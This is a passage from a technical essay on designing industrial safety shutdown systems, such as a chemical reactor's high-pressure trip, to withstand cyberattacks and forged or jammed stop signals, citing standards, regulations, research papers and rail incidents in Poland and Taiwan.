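The detailed advice has changed faster than the standards. ISA-TR84.00.09, the ISA report on cybersecurity to which IEC 61511 refers, dates from 2013 and was in its second edition by 2017, and BSI's reading list has a version from 2024. The list also includes OG-0086, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial plants. Ladkin welcomed it in 2017 because it told plants how to deal with the weaknesses of particular devices, which the international standards don't do. Such guidance is easier to revise than a standard, but plants outside Britain don't have to follow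 the HSE's.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon go further than the safety standards, at least for machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. It covers equipment such as presses and cranes, so it won't cover most of a chemical plant's shutdown system.

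Under section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, "protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a dangerous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of any interference with its software, lawful or unlawful. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where the circumstances and risks call for it. IEC 61508 uses the same test of foreseeability to decide whether engineers should analyse an attack. Under the regulation, a machine that can't withstand such an attack may not be sold.

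A new standard, EN 50742, will set out how to comply. According to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), its scope includes both accidental and intentional corruption of hardware, software and data. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by a firm that sells compliance software, describes two routes. Manufacturers who already work to IEC 62443 can use its development processes and requirements. Others can analyse the threats to each safety function and assign it a "safety-related security level", from 0 for a completely isolated network to 3 where an attack is highly probable or almost certain. The analysis covers how exposed the machine is, how capable the attacker might be and how much time they would have.

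This second route assigns the security level to the safety function, as is done with a SIL, which should make it easier for a safety engineer to see what protects a particular stop. The security level and the SIL are still not comparable, because the new level still describes a potential attack and contains no probability of failure. This route also requires estimating likelihood again, which Braband found difficult.

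In October 2026, three months before the Regulation applies, EN 50742 was in its final vote. Manufacturers normally rely on harmonised standards, which give them a legal presumption that a machine conforms. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that the European Commission expects to carry over the vast majority of the more than 800 existing standards before the end of 2026, with restrictions where they don't cover a new requirement. One of the Commission's examples is the standard for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics. Its possible restrictions cover protection against corruption and the reliability of control systems. If they are applied, a manufacturer who follows the standard fully would still have to show by other means that an intruder can't make the rollers dangerous.

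## What a stop mechanism needs when its failures may be chosen

A company that has to show that an intruder can't defeat a safety function needs something to offer in place of a PFD. It can list what an attacker would have to control to make the stop fail, without estimating how likely anyone is to get that far. For the reactor, the claim would take this form:

*The inlet valve closes within t seconds of the pressure passing 10 bar, whatever an attacker does, unless the attacker controls every part in one of the following sets.*

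An ordinary fault tree already contains the combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident, which engineers call cut sets. They normally multiply the probabilities of the failures within each set. For the adversarial claim, they keep the sets but drop the probabilities, and ask who could reach every part in any one set.

"Whatever an attacker does" means that a compromised part may send any signal at any time, like a traitor in the Byzantine generals problem. Engineers can therefore list parts instead of methods of attack. StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out that nobody can show that an attack tree, the security counterpart of a fault tree, is complete, because it contains only the attacks its authors thought of. A list of parts is shorter and changes less often, but it can also be incomplete, since an intruder may add a part that isn't on any drawing, such as a USB device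 with a wireless connection.

Marszal and McGlone (2019) write in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* that, in a plant designed by their method, an attacker with ample training on the plant could sit at an operator station with full access to every terminal and still do no physical damage, though the process might shut down. This may be wrong for a given plant, but anyone can test it by looking for a way to do damage from the operator station.

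The reactor's single-channel trip supports only a weak claim. Suppose the owner has moved the logic controller to a central building, where it reads the pressure sensor over a wire and sends commands over a data link to a receiver beside the valve. Engineers program the controller from a workstation on the plant network. An attacker who controls any one of the sensor, the controller, the workstation, the link, the receiver or the valve can then prevent a trip. Trying to shorten that list leads to six requirements.

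### Running needs a permission that expires

If the receiver keeps the feed flowing until a stop command arrives, an attacker who blocks the link can keep the valve open at any pressure. The two generals problem shows that acknowledgements don't solve this.

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by the enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B then won't attack unless he knows the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

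Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that no number of messages is enough for a joint attack, even if every messenger gets through. If no message arrives, general B doesn't know about the plan, so there can't be a joint attack. Suppose some plan works, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack too, even if the last messenger is captured. The plan therefore works without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it needed the fewest.

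The reactor has the same problem if separate receivers control its two liquids and both valves must close together. If an attacker can block the link, no exchange of commands and acknowledgements can make either receiver certain that the other will act.

The generals are stuck because neither attacks unless a message arrives. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general result that where messages may not arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would be so without any messages. The designer can avoid this problem by making the system stop when no messages arrive. The controller sends each receiver a permission to run that is valid for five seconds, and renews it every two seconds while the pressure is below 10 bar. When a permission runs out, the receiver cuts the current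 to its valve.

Computer scientists call such a permission a lease. For a lease to work, according to *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021), the period counted by the party that grants it must cover the whole period counted by the holder. Both sides have this rule in advance, so after a little over five seconds the controller can rely on a receiver having cut the current, even without a message. The two clocks don't have to show the same time, according to *Bodega* (2025), as long as they run at nearly the same speed. With a tolerance of a tenth of a second, the receiver stops after 4.9 seconds on its own clock and the controller waits for 5.1.

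An attacker might block the permissions to only one of the two receivers. To keep this from leaving one valve closed and the other open indefinitely, the controller can renew permissions only when both receivers have confirmed the last one. The unblocked receiver then gets at most one more renewal, and its valve closes about two seconds after the other.

If permission to run expires unless it is renewed, the design no longer has to assume that a blocked signal will be discovered. Blocking the renewal shuts the plant down within seconds, so the fault doesn't stay hidden until a test or a demand. But a poor link or deliberate jamming can also shut the plant down. A longer permission tolerates more lost messages but gives a runaway more time.

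The weak point of a lease is the clock that times it. Trach and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a computer's operating system and sets its clock back, or slows it, so that a lease never seems to run out. The attacker can also pause a program after it has checked the lease and before it acts on the result. Their remedy for cloud computers relies on the clock only while the processor runs without interruption, and checks the clock's speed against instructions whose duration the attacker can't change. In most tests this slowed programs by no more than 5 per cent. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes a system that shuts down a whole program if it can't renew a lease of a few seconds. A reactor can use a simpler device, a timer relay that opens unless regular pulses keep it closed and has no clock for an intruder to reset.

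### Whatever keeps the plant running needs proof of origin and freshness

An attacker who can't gain anything by blocking permissions may forge them instead, or record one while the reactor is at 6 bar and replay it later. The receiver therefore has to check who sent each permission and whether it is new. It can send the controller a random number, which the controller includes in its next permission and signs with a secret key. A recorded permission would contain the wrong number. The receiver should count the five seconds from when it sent the number. Otherwise, an attacker could hold back a genuine permission for a minute and then deliver it.

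Resets and bypasses need the same proof, since a forged reset restarts the feed and a forged bypass disables the trip. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal says an intruder could, for example, bypass a safety function or change an alarm's set point. Bypasses should also expire automatically, so that nobody could accidentally leave the four-hour bypass for the yearly test in place. A stop command shouldn't need proof, because ignoring a genuine one is more dangerous than obeying a false one, though this makes false stops easy to cause.

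The ordinary calculation treats a false message that passes its check as a rare accident with a known, steady rate. Requiring signatures replaces that assumption, because forgery then depends on whether the attacker has the key. Somebody must also create, store and replace the keys, and losing one can stop the plant.

A signature proves where a message came from but not that it is true. If an attacker feeds the controller a steady false sensor reading of 6 bar while the real pressure is 12 bar, the controller will still sign valid permissions. An intruder with stolen credentials, as at the Saudi plant, may not need to forge anything.

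### At least one path has nothing to reprogram

An intruder who reprograms the controller can make it issue valid permissions indefinitely. At least one way of reaching the safe state must therefore use no program and allow no remote access. Marszal and McGlone list common devices that qualify, including relief valves, discs that burst at a set pressure, check valves that allow flow in only one direction, and mechanical trips that stop a machine when it spins too fast. The reactor already has a relief valve, but it is too small for the fastest reactions.

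In *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants*, Marszal describes a reactor that no mechanical device can protect. It uses hydrogen to remove impurities from a chemical, and cool hydrogen fed between its catalyst layers carries off the heat. If that flow stops, the reaction heats itself until the vessel and its pipes melt. A relief valve can't prevent this, and a stronger vessel wouldn't help because the temperature has no upper limit.

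Marszal proposes an "analog mimic", a copy of the digital trip made from simple electrical parts. A second temperature sensor produces a current that rises with the temperature. When the current reaches a set value, a relay opens a contact in the circuit that holds the shut-off valve open, and the valve closes regardless of what the digital controller is doing. The same arrangement would suit the high-pressure trip, with a second pressure sensor and a relay set at 10 bar. The relay would share the valve's circuit with the receiver, and either could cut the current.

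Marszal and McGlone's book shows a cheaper version that splits the signal from the existing transmitter, the device that turns the sensor's measurement into a current. This version is weaker if the transmitter contains a processor that somebody can recalibrate over a network, because a bad calibration would give both paths the same false reading. Even the version with its own sensor uses the same valve as the digital trip, so neither can shut off the flow if that valve has rusted open.

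The requirement replaces layer independence. LOPA gives separate credit to the control system, the operator and the trip, but one intruder may defeat all three, leaving only the spring or the relay. The relay is another device to buy, calibrate and test, and it adds another source of spurious trips. It can compare a pressure with a limit, but it can't run the more complicated logic that some trips need. It can also fail at random, so it still needs a PFD, and someone standing next to it can change its setting.

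### Independent safeguards share no path

The relay and the controller are independent against an attacker only if no single thing gives access to both. Engineers can check this by listing everything that can change each safeguard's behaviour, including networks, accounts, laptops, update servers and people. If an item appears on both lists, the two safeguards count as one against anybody who controls it. A small beta factor can't show that the safeguards are independent against an attacker, because it describes a mix of accidental causes.

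De Salis (2021), in *CYBER and IEC61511*, stresses that the zones of IEC 62443 are not safeguards, although they help show what else an intruder can reach after getting into one part of a network. De Salis, who helps write the standards on both safety and security, also wants safeguards of different kinds. Guidance from Britain's HSE once acknowledged that such diversity matters, but de Salis criticises a newer version for having "no special requirements" for it.

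This list of shared items replaces channel independence and the β that corrects it. Meeting the requirement is expensive because sharing saves money. De Salis notes that manufacturers can build one controller for both ordinary control and safety, and that plants can stock one set of spares. StJohn-Green and Wetherill warn that a combined system may be independent enough to withstand accidents but not attacks. They report that after Triton at least one supplier advised its customers not to leave the safety system permanently connected to the control network.

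Nobody can prove that a shared path doesn't exist. A contractor may connect two networks temporarily and forget to disconnect them, so engineers have to check the lists against the plant itself as well as its drawings.

### Changing the safety logic takes someone at the cabinet

Remote access lets an attacker work from miles away at no physical risk, as de Salis points out. Changes to the trip's program, limits or voting should therefore require a person at the controller. The controller's key switch should physically disconnect the circuit that writes to its memory. Having software read the key's position is not enough, because the malware at the Saudi plant, once installed, worked whatever the key's position.

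A key switch that blocks program changes is also safer than relying on finding them later, because an altered program may pass a proof test. However, every update then requires someone to turn the key in person, which delays security fixes. Staff may also be tempted to leave the switch in the position that allows changes, as they did at the Saudi plant. A spring that turns the key back would make this permission expire as well.

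People on site can still defeat the requirement. StJohn-Green and Wetherill imagine a disgruntled employee who wants a storage tank to overflow. They think somebody who knew the instruments and could reach them could disable both the control and safety systems relatively easily. An honest engineer may also bring an infected laptop to the cabinet or make a mistake there. De Salis describes a maintenance engineer who spent a weekend replacing a faulty SIL 2 controller with another manufacturer's SIL 2 controller. When a government inspector asked a week later how the engineer had changed the proof test interval for the new model, the engineer did not know what that meant. De Salis recommends tagging every safeguard that has to withstand attack, so that nobody alters it or the equipment around it by mistake.

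### The stop is faster than the harm

A stop that works every time can still come too late. Suppose that an accidental loss of cooling raises the reactor's pressure by 0.05 bar per second, and that an attacker who also opens the feed fully adds another 0.1. If the attacker blocks the link just after a renewal, the permission lasts up to five more seconds and the valve takes three to close. The liquids already in the vessel then react and add half a bar. Starting from the 10 bar limit, the worst case is:

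10 + (0.15 × 8) + 0.5 = 11.7 bar

This is just below the vessel's design pressure of 12 bar. If the owner later fits a larger feed pump that lets the attacker add 0.2 bar per second, the pressure reaches 12.5 bar and the stop is too slow, although neither the trip nor its PFD has changed. The calculation has to use the fastest rise that the pumps and pipes physically allow, even if no accident has produced it. A plate with a small hole, fitted in the feed pipe, would restore the margin by limiting the flow, and an attacker could not enlarge the hole through software.

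The stop must be fast enough at the worst moment an attacker could choose. This requirement replaces demand independence, so the average over all moments no longer matters. Meeting it takes a lower limit, a smaller feed or a faster valve, and a lower limit causes more spurious trips. The stop also does nothing about harm done without crossing the limit. For example, an attacker could cycle the pressure between 6 and 9 bar for months to fatigue the metal.

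If all six requirements are met, the reactor's owner can make the much stronger claim that the inlet valve closes within eight seconds of the pressure passing 10 bar, unless the attacker controls the valve or its wiring, or controls both the hard-wired relay and the digital trip's sensor, controller or receiver. Each of these sets includes a component that an attacker can change only on site.

### Recovering fast enough to keep running

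Some systems can't simply stop, so their designers try to regain control of the compromised part while everything else keeps running. In *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, Badr and Al Maruf (2025) prove that such a system stays safe under repeated attacks if every part recovers fast enough.

Their proof starts from a safety margin c, which for the reactor could be the 6 bar between its normal pressure and the 12 bar design limit. For each part of the system they calculate the fastest rate at which an attacker who controls it could use up the margin. Call this rate r, and let T be the time the part needs to recover. The system stays safe if:

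r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … ≤ c

An attacker who takes over the reactor's feed uses up 0.1 bar of the pressure margin per second, and one who takes over its cooling uses up 0.05. If the feed recovers in 30 seconds and the cooling in 40, the attacker can use up 3 + 2 = 5 bar of the 6-bar margin. The worst effects add up to the same total whatever the order or overlap of the attacks, so the designers don't have to examine every possible sequence. If the feed took 45 seconds to recover, the total would be 6.5 bar and the guarantee would no longer hold.

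The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The system starts with the full margin, and its normal control never reduces the margin below c.
- The attacker can't push a pump or heater beyond its physical limits.
- Each part has a guaranteed maximum recovery time.
- The attacker compromises each part at most once in a round of attacks.
- The next round begins only after normal control has had time to restore the margin.

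An attacker has good reason to break the last two. If recovery means restarting a controller that still has the same flaw, the intruder may get back in within seconds. Recovery therefore has to keep the intruder out, at least until the pressure is back to normal. The result also covers only attacks on the commands to equipment such as valves and heaters. Badr and Al Maruf leave attacks on sensors and communication links to future work, so the proof does not cover an intruder who forges a steady pressure reading of 6 bar.

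They tested the method on a simulated building with three connected rooms, whose average temperature had to stay between 15 and 20 °C. To avoid excess caution, they divided the margin into eight bands and calculated a separate worst rate for each. With recovery times of about 9 milliseconds for two rooms and 101 for the third, which had a weaker heater, the attacker could use up at most 4.85 of a margin of 5, so the building was guaranteed to stay within its limits. It did so in the simulations, whether the attacks came together, one after another or partly overlapping. When they lengthened the recovery times by between a quarter and two fifths, to 11.6 and 140 milliseconds, simultaneous attacks pushed the temperature out of range. The simulated rooms change temperature far faster than real ones, so the specific times mean little for real buildings.

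### Searching a plant for accidents an attacker could cause

A refinery may have thousands of accident scenarios and can't fit a hard-wired relay for each. Engineers can use Marszal and McGlone's method, Security PHA Review, to find the ones that need attention. It starts from the process hazard analysis (PHA), the study that plants already carry out to identify accidents, usually as a HAZOP. For each scenario in that study, the team checks whether an attacker could produce its cause through the control system and also disable every safeguard. If both are possible, the scenario is "hackable", and the team looks at how bad the accident would be. It can then add a safeguard that an intruder can't reach, or assign a security level that matches the consequences.

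| Scenario | Can an attacker cause it? | Can an attacker disable every safeguard? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much pressure in a fuel gas vessel | Yes, by closing a control valve | No, it has a relief valve | No action |
| Hydrogen reactor overheats, and a fire could kill one person | Yes, by stopping the cooling flow | Yes, two alarms and a digital trip | SL 2 |
| The same reactor releases a toxic cloud that kills several people off site | Yes | Yes | SL 4, or a hard-wired trip |
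| Worker adds two bags of a chemical instead of three | No | Not examined | No action |

Marszal thinks most plants would need difficult and expensive changes to reach SL 4, which makes the relay look cheap by comparison. Each zone takes the highest level that any of its scenarios needs, so one relay may lower the requirement for a whole zone. ISA's *Building a Resilient World* recommends the same search for scenarios whose cause and barriers can all be hacked.

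The method is attractive because it needs no attack rate and uses a study the plant already has, but its results are only as good as that study. Marszal says that a HAZOP covers basically every combination of random failures, but Frempong-Kore and colleagues found that the dam's HAZOP did not require anyone to consider a false water level together with a silenced alarm. StJohn-Green and Wetherill add that an attacker may make possible a condition that the original team dismissed as not credible. De Salis reports that regulators increasingly regard HAZOP as the wrong tool for assessing cyberattacks, and prefers to start from a list of the plant's possible major accidents.

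The yes-or-no test can also clear a hazard too easily. Applied mechanically, it would clear the reactor's runaway reaction because nobody can hack the relief valve, even though an attacker can cause one too fast for the valve to handle. The team also has to ask whether the remaining safeguard can handle the worst demand an attacker could create. The bag example has a similar weakness, because the worker may read the number of bags from a screen, and an intruder who can freeze an operator's display can presumably change a recipe.

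The completed study is dangerous because it describes which failures would destroy the plant. Marszal says that a HAZOP in the wrong hands is an instruction manual for blowing up the plant, and advises companies to secure it. McGlone adds in *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* that plants still need their normal cybersecurity assessments. The review covers only accidents in the hazard study, and an intruder can do plenty of other harm.

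### How the written argument changes

In several industries, including nuclear power, railways and offshore oil, companies have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The case divides a general claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) took an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump and worked out how each claim would change if somebody might attack the device.

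| Part of the argument | Ordinary safety case | Security-informed safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Often leaves the surroundings implicit | States who might attack and with what resources |
| Supply | The delivered device matches the one that was tested | Nobody has tampered with it on the way |
| Development tools | The tools may contain mistakes | The tools may insert malicious code or hide what they find |
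| Future | The device copes with broken parts and changed surroundings | It also copes with new attacks, and with defences that weaken as attackers improve |
| Secrecy | Usually absent | Leaks don't make a successful attack much easier |

A large part of the case needed new material, and sometimes the design had to change too. The reactor's case would keep the claim that the trip's PFD is below 0.005, because valves still rust. It would add the claim that the valve closes within eight seconds unless an attacker controls one of the named sets of parts, with evidence for each of the six requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues worked with an outline, so their study shows where an argument has to change, but not whether plants with such arguments suffer fewer successful attacks.

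Practical guidance is still incomplete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of engineers, published *Security Informed Safety* (2025) because engineers had little advice on how to structure a joint safety and security argument. The club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page from the same year lists guidance on evaluating the combined risks as in development.

The argument also needs more upkeep than an ordinary safety case. StJohn-Green and Wetherill say that the timing of security reassessments shouldn't be based on the calendar. Staff have to recognise when an assessment is no longer valid, so somebody must follow news of software flaws and know which claims depend on which software. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that weakening defences may also reduce how long installed equipment remains acceptable.

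*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording anything that could undermine a claim. Each card states which claim is at risk, why the problem matters, who found it, when and where it could arise, and how staff will watch for it. A card for the reactor might cover the claim that no laptop can reach both the controller and the relay's transmitter. The trigger would be the purchase of a transmitter that technicians can adjust over a network, and whoever approves purchases would have to check for it.

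A good case can also show that an alarming report doesn't apply. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) describe a security researcher who claimed in 2013, after a demonstration on a flight simulator, to be able to hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. They argue that a proper case would have checked whether the simulator matched certified flight systems and found that it didn't. The owner's evidence needs the same check. If the owner tests the reactor's eight-second claim on a simulator, the simulated attacker has to be able to do everything a real one could.

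## When the stop itself is the attack

The main objection to stopping on any doubt is that it gives attackers an easy and reliable way to halt production. If the reactor's valve closes whenever its permission to run expires, anyone who can block the data link for five seconds can shut the plant down, without a password or any knowledge of chemistry. Sending a false stop command may be even easier, because the receiver obeys stop commands without checking who sent them.

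Two railways have already had this problem. One night in August 2023, somebody broadcast the Polish railways' emergency stop signal near Szczecin. More than 20 trains stopped at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik as saying, "Everybody could do this. Even teenagers trolling." People had described the command for years on Polish forums about radio and trains.

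In April 2026 a false alarm stopped four high-speed trains in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged a university student with sending it over the operator's radio system. 張's *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年* (2026) adds that the control centre's computer forwarded the alarm to nearby drivers, who braked by hand. Prosecutors think the student was merely curious about radio.

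The objection is weaker when the intruder is already inside the plant's network. As SANS argued about Triton, such an intruder can already stop production through the control system, so a forged trip adds little. A system that stops when in doubt mainly helps outsiders who have a transmitter but no other access.

### What a false stop costs

The most obvious harm is lost production, as in the two shutdowns at the Saudi plant. Gizmodo's *Poland's Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack* reports that the state railways said passengers were never in danger, so the harm in Poland seems to have been limited to lost service.

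A stop can itself be dangerous. IEC 61508 classes a spurious trip as a "safe failure", on the assumption that the equipment ends up in its safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives two counterexamples: an airbag that inflates while the car is moving, and a valve that closes on the outlet of a vessel separating oil from gas. The hydrogen reactor described earlier is another, because the hydrogen carries off the heat. A forged command to cut off the hydrogen would start the runaway that the trip is meant to prevent.

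Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, found a similar problem when they analysed an experimental self-driving vehicle. An attacker who falsified the data going to its route planner could make the vehicle brake at a chosen moment, such as when it was in the middle of a junction. The vehicle also began an emergency stop whenever its cruise control failed, and the researchers listed stopping too often as a hazard in its own right.

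IEC 61508 covers hazards created by a shutdown only in a note. As *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes it, the hazard analysis should consider whether activating a safety function, either on a real demand or spuriously, "will give rise to a new hazard". If it will, the designers may need another safety function to deal with that hazard, and an attacker can then try to trigger or disable the new function too.

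Even where the stopped state is harmless, operators have to restart the plant. In *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list stress on components and hazards during restoration among the effects of a spurious trip.

The remaining cost falls on the trip itself, because staff who stop trusting it may bypass it. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives this as a reason to keep false trips rare. If staff bypass the trip for a fraction f of the year, the chance that it fails on a random demand is:

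P(failure on demand) = f + (1 − f) × PFD

The reactor's single-channel trip has a PFD of 0.0044 and a target of 0.005, which leaves room for about five and a half hours of bypass a year. The yearly proof test uses four of those hours. If staff bypass the trip for an eight-hour shift to look for the fault behind a false alarm, that one bypass puts the PFD over the target. Six such shifts in a year take the trip out of SIL 2.

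Those figures assume that dangerous events still occur at random. An attacker can forge stops until the staff bypass the trip, then cause a runaway while the bypass is on. The attacker doesn't need to reprogram anything, because the staff have disabled the trip themselves.

### Random trips and forged ones

IEC 61511 requires designers to state a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. Neither standard says how to calculate one, so Ye derives formulas from those for the PFD. Let λ be the rate at which one channel calls for a trip without cause, and D the average repair time. In a 1ooN arrangement any channel can trip the plant, so the rate is simply Nλ. In a 2oo3 arrangement a second channel must misfire while the first is under repair, unless a shared cause affects both:

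2oo3: spurious trip rate ≈ 6((1 − β)λ)²D + βλ

Suppose each of the reactor's channels misfires five times per million hours, repairs take a day, and β is 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Spurious trips |
|---|---|
| One channel | once in 23 years |
| 1oo2 | once in 11 years |
| 2oo3 | once in 450 years |

The calculation can also include false demands, in which working equipment responds to a false sign of danger. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector reacting to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. They add the rates of such events to the total and assume spurious trips follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate. Under that assumption, a 1oo2 reactor that has just had a spurious trip has about one chance in 600 of another within a week.

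Forged trips are different, because a method that worked once will probably work again until somebody fixes the weakness. In Poland, trains stopped again on 27 August, on the line between Warsaw and Białystok. An attacker can also wait until a vehicle reaches a junction, whereas the timing of a stop caused by sunlight doesn't depend on where the vehicle is. The 450-year figure for 2oo3 doesn't account for an attacker who can forge two votes, and who could stop the plant tonight and again after the restart.

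A long record without incidents doesn't help much either. The Taiwanese incident was the first of its kind in nearly 20 years, according to another Chinese-language report, 李's *高鐵無線電遭盜接 鐵道局揪3缺失* (2026). The day before it, an engineer could reasonably have estimated a rate below one incident in 20 years.

### A safety check that lets the attacker in

An attacker may want the response to an alarm more than the stop itself. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to search for such attacks. The paper's attacker has a foothold in a company's office network and uses only known software flaws. This attacker can't change the safety procedures but can feed false readings to the people who follow them.

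They combined three kinds of diagram that engineers usually draw separately: a fault tree, an attack graph and an event tree. An attack graph maps the steps open to an intruder, and an event tree lists the safety responses to a fault in order, with the result of each. In their method, all three diagrams describe the same set of facts, such as "the workstation is online". A planning program then searches for any sequence of attacks, faults and responses that ends in a chosen accident.

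The planner was tested to see whether an intruder in the office network could make a chemical reactor rupture. The test bench combined real network software with a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical plant model. Given only the attack graph and the fault tree, the planner found a way to lower the reactor's pressure but no way to rupture the reactor.

With the event trees included, it found a path of 19 steps. The intruder causes a pressure fault, an alarm sounds, and the operator recognises it. The procedure then requires staff to connect an engineering workstation, which is normally disconnected, and inspect the controller's program. Once it is connected, the intruder can use the workstation to load a false pressure setting into the controller. The plant may appear to the operator to have recovered while the faults build up to a rupture.

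The comparison with ordinary attack graphs slightly overstates the new method's advantage. In the model, the last faults before the rupture can occur only after the event tree has finished, so a version without event trees could never reach a rupture, whatever the intruder did. Two other tests are more convincing. When the operator skipped the inspection, the workstation stayed offline and the new route didn't open. When Podder and colleagues isolated the workstation during the inspection, the attack failed at the step where the intruder looks for it. Together these tests suggest that the connection is the cause, and they support keeping the workstation isolated. Skipping the inspection would be a poor remedy, since its purpose is to find faults.

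The response in this example was a diagnostic check in a simulated plant, so it doesn't show that a forged trip would give an attacker the same access at a real site. But staff also have to investigate false trips, often by connecting equipment that is normally offline. A key switch that physically blocks program changes would have stopped this attack, unless someone had turned the key for the inspection.

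### Is jamming harmless?

In *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion about forced stops. They considered six attacks on IO-Link Wireless, which connects factory sensors and actuators to a controller by radio, and rated each as having a safety impact or none.

| Attack | Safety impact |
|---|---|
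| Flooding the controller with messages | No |
| Jamming the radio channels | No |
| Replaying recorded messages | No |
| Forging a message without the key | Yes |
| Forging a message with a stolen key | Yes |
| Taking over a device | Yes |

The attacks rated "No" only delay or block messages. Safety equipment normally responds by entering a safe state, so the attacker causes only downtime. The protocol cannot prevent flooding or jamming, and Doebbert and colleagues recommend a separate listening device to detect them early.

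For the reactor's inlet valve, the rating is right about the stop itself, because jamming the link closes the valve and a reactor with no fresh feed is safe. But the rating is for a generic use, and whether stopping is safe depends on the machine, not the radio protocol. If the same link carried commands to the self-driving vehicle, jamming it while the vehicle was in a junction could cause a crash. The rating also leaves out what follows the stop, including the restart and any bypass that staff may fit after repeated false alarms. "No safety impact" should therefore be judged for a specific machine and the people who run it.

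One of their proposals shows how a defence against forgery can make stopping easier. The messages are short, with room for only a three- or four-byte authentication code. To prevent an attacker from guessing codes until one works, the controller would go into a fail state after too many wrong codes. With a four-byte code and three tries, the chance of a correct guess is below one in a billion, but anybody who sends three wrong codes can stop the machine. Allowing ten tries would still keep the chance below one in 100 million. That would prevent some stops due to radio noise, though an attacker can send ten wrong codes about as easily as three.

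### Making false stops rarer or milder

Designers can reduce the damage from forced stops in several ways, but each weakens the guarantee that the plant will stop when it must.

Designers can provide more than one safe state. A vehicle that loses a signal could pull over instead of braking where it is, and a hydrogen reactor could shut off one flow and keep another running. But a program that relies on sensors usually has to choose between the states, and an attacker who controls the program or the sensors can select the wrong one. A plain relay avoids this problem because it has only one response. Pulling over also needs working steering, while braking to a halt may need only a spring.

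A stop can be limited to part of a system. The Taiwanese control centre forwarded the alarm only to trains near its source, and the four trains lost a total of 48 minutes. In Germany, a fault in the railway radio system halted trains across the whole country on 23 June 2026. Engineers fixed it in about 90 minutes and found no sign of an attack, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026). Jamming that caused the same loss of signal would presumably have stopped the same trains. A partial stop can be risky, however, because the danger may extend beyond the part that is stopped. For example, stopping one of the reactor's two liquids while the other keeps flowing could be worse than stopping neither.

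Stops can also come in stages, with a warning or a reduced feed before the full shutdown, but this takes time that the plant may not have. In the worst case calculated earlier, the reactor's pressure rose by 0.15 bar per second and peaked at 11.7 bar in a vessel designed for 12. At that rate, a first stage that only sounded a warning would use up the remaining 0.3 bar in two seconds.

Limiting who may trigger a stop deals with forgery more directly. 李 reports that after the Taiwanese incident, the railway regulator found failings in monitoring, the management of identification codes and the safekeeping of equipment, and the operator added encrypted identity checks. But a check can reject a genuine alarm. Rejecting one in a thousand would raise the failure probability of the reactor's trip from 0.0044 to 0.0054, which is over the target. A reader commenting on Schneier's article made the same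 point by citing *The Railway Children*, in which children prevent a disaster by waving a red flag at a train. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone standing at a machine stop that machine, but require proof of identity for a remote command that stops many. Identity checks do not help against jamming, which triggers a stop by blocking messages, so there is no sender to identify.

Finally, bypasses can expire automatically, so that one false alarm doesn't leave the trip disabled for months. When a bypass expires, the trip and its false alarms return, so staff under pressure will be tempted to keep renewing the bypass. A limit on renewals forces the plant to shut down until somebody finds the cause of the false alarms. An attacker who is watching can still use the hours before the bypass expires. IEC 61511 reduces that danger by calling for bypasses that leave the alarms and manual shutdown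 working, but somebody has to be ready to use them.

### When to prefer a false stop

Let h be the chance that a stop and restart cause an accident, and m the chance that carrying on through a real danger causes one of the same severity. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is safer when:

p > h/m

Suppose that one reactor restart in 10,000 bursts the vessel, and that when the trip misses a real demand, the relief valve fails to prevent a burst one time in ten. Then h/m is 0.0001/0.1, or one in a thousand. On safety grounds alone, the designer should accept up to a thousand false stops to avoid one missed demand, which is a strong case for stopping on slight evidence.

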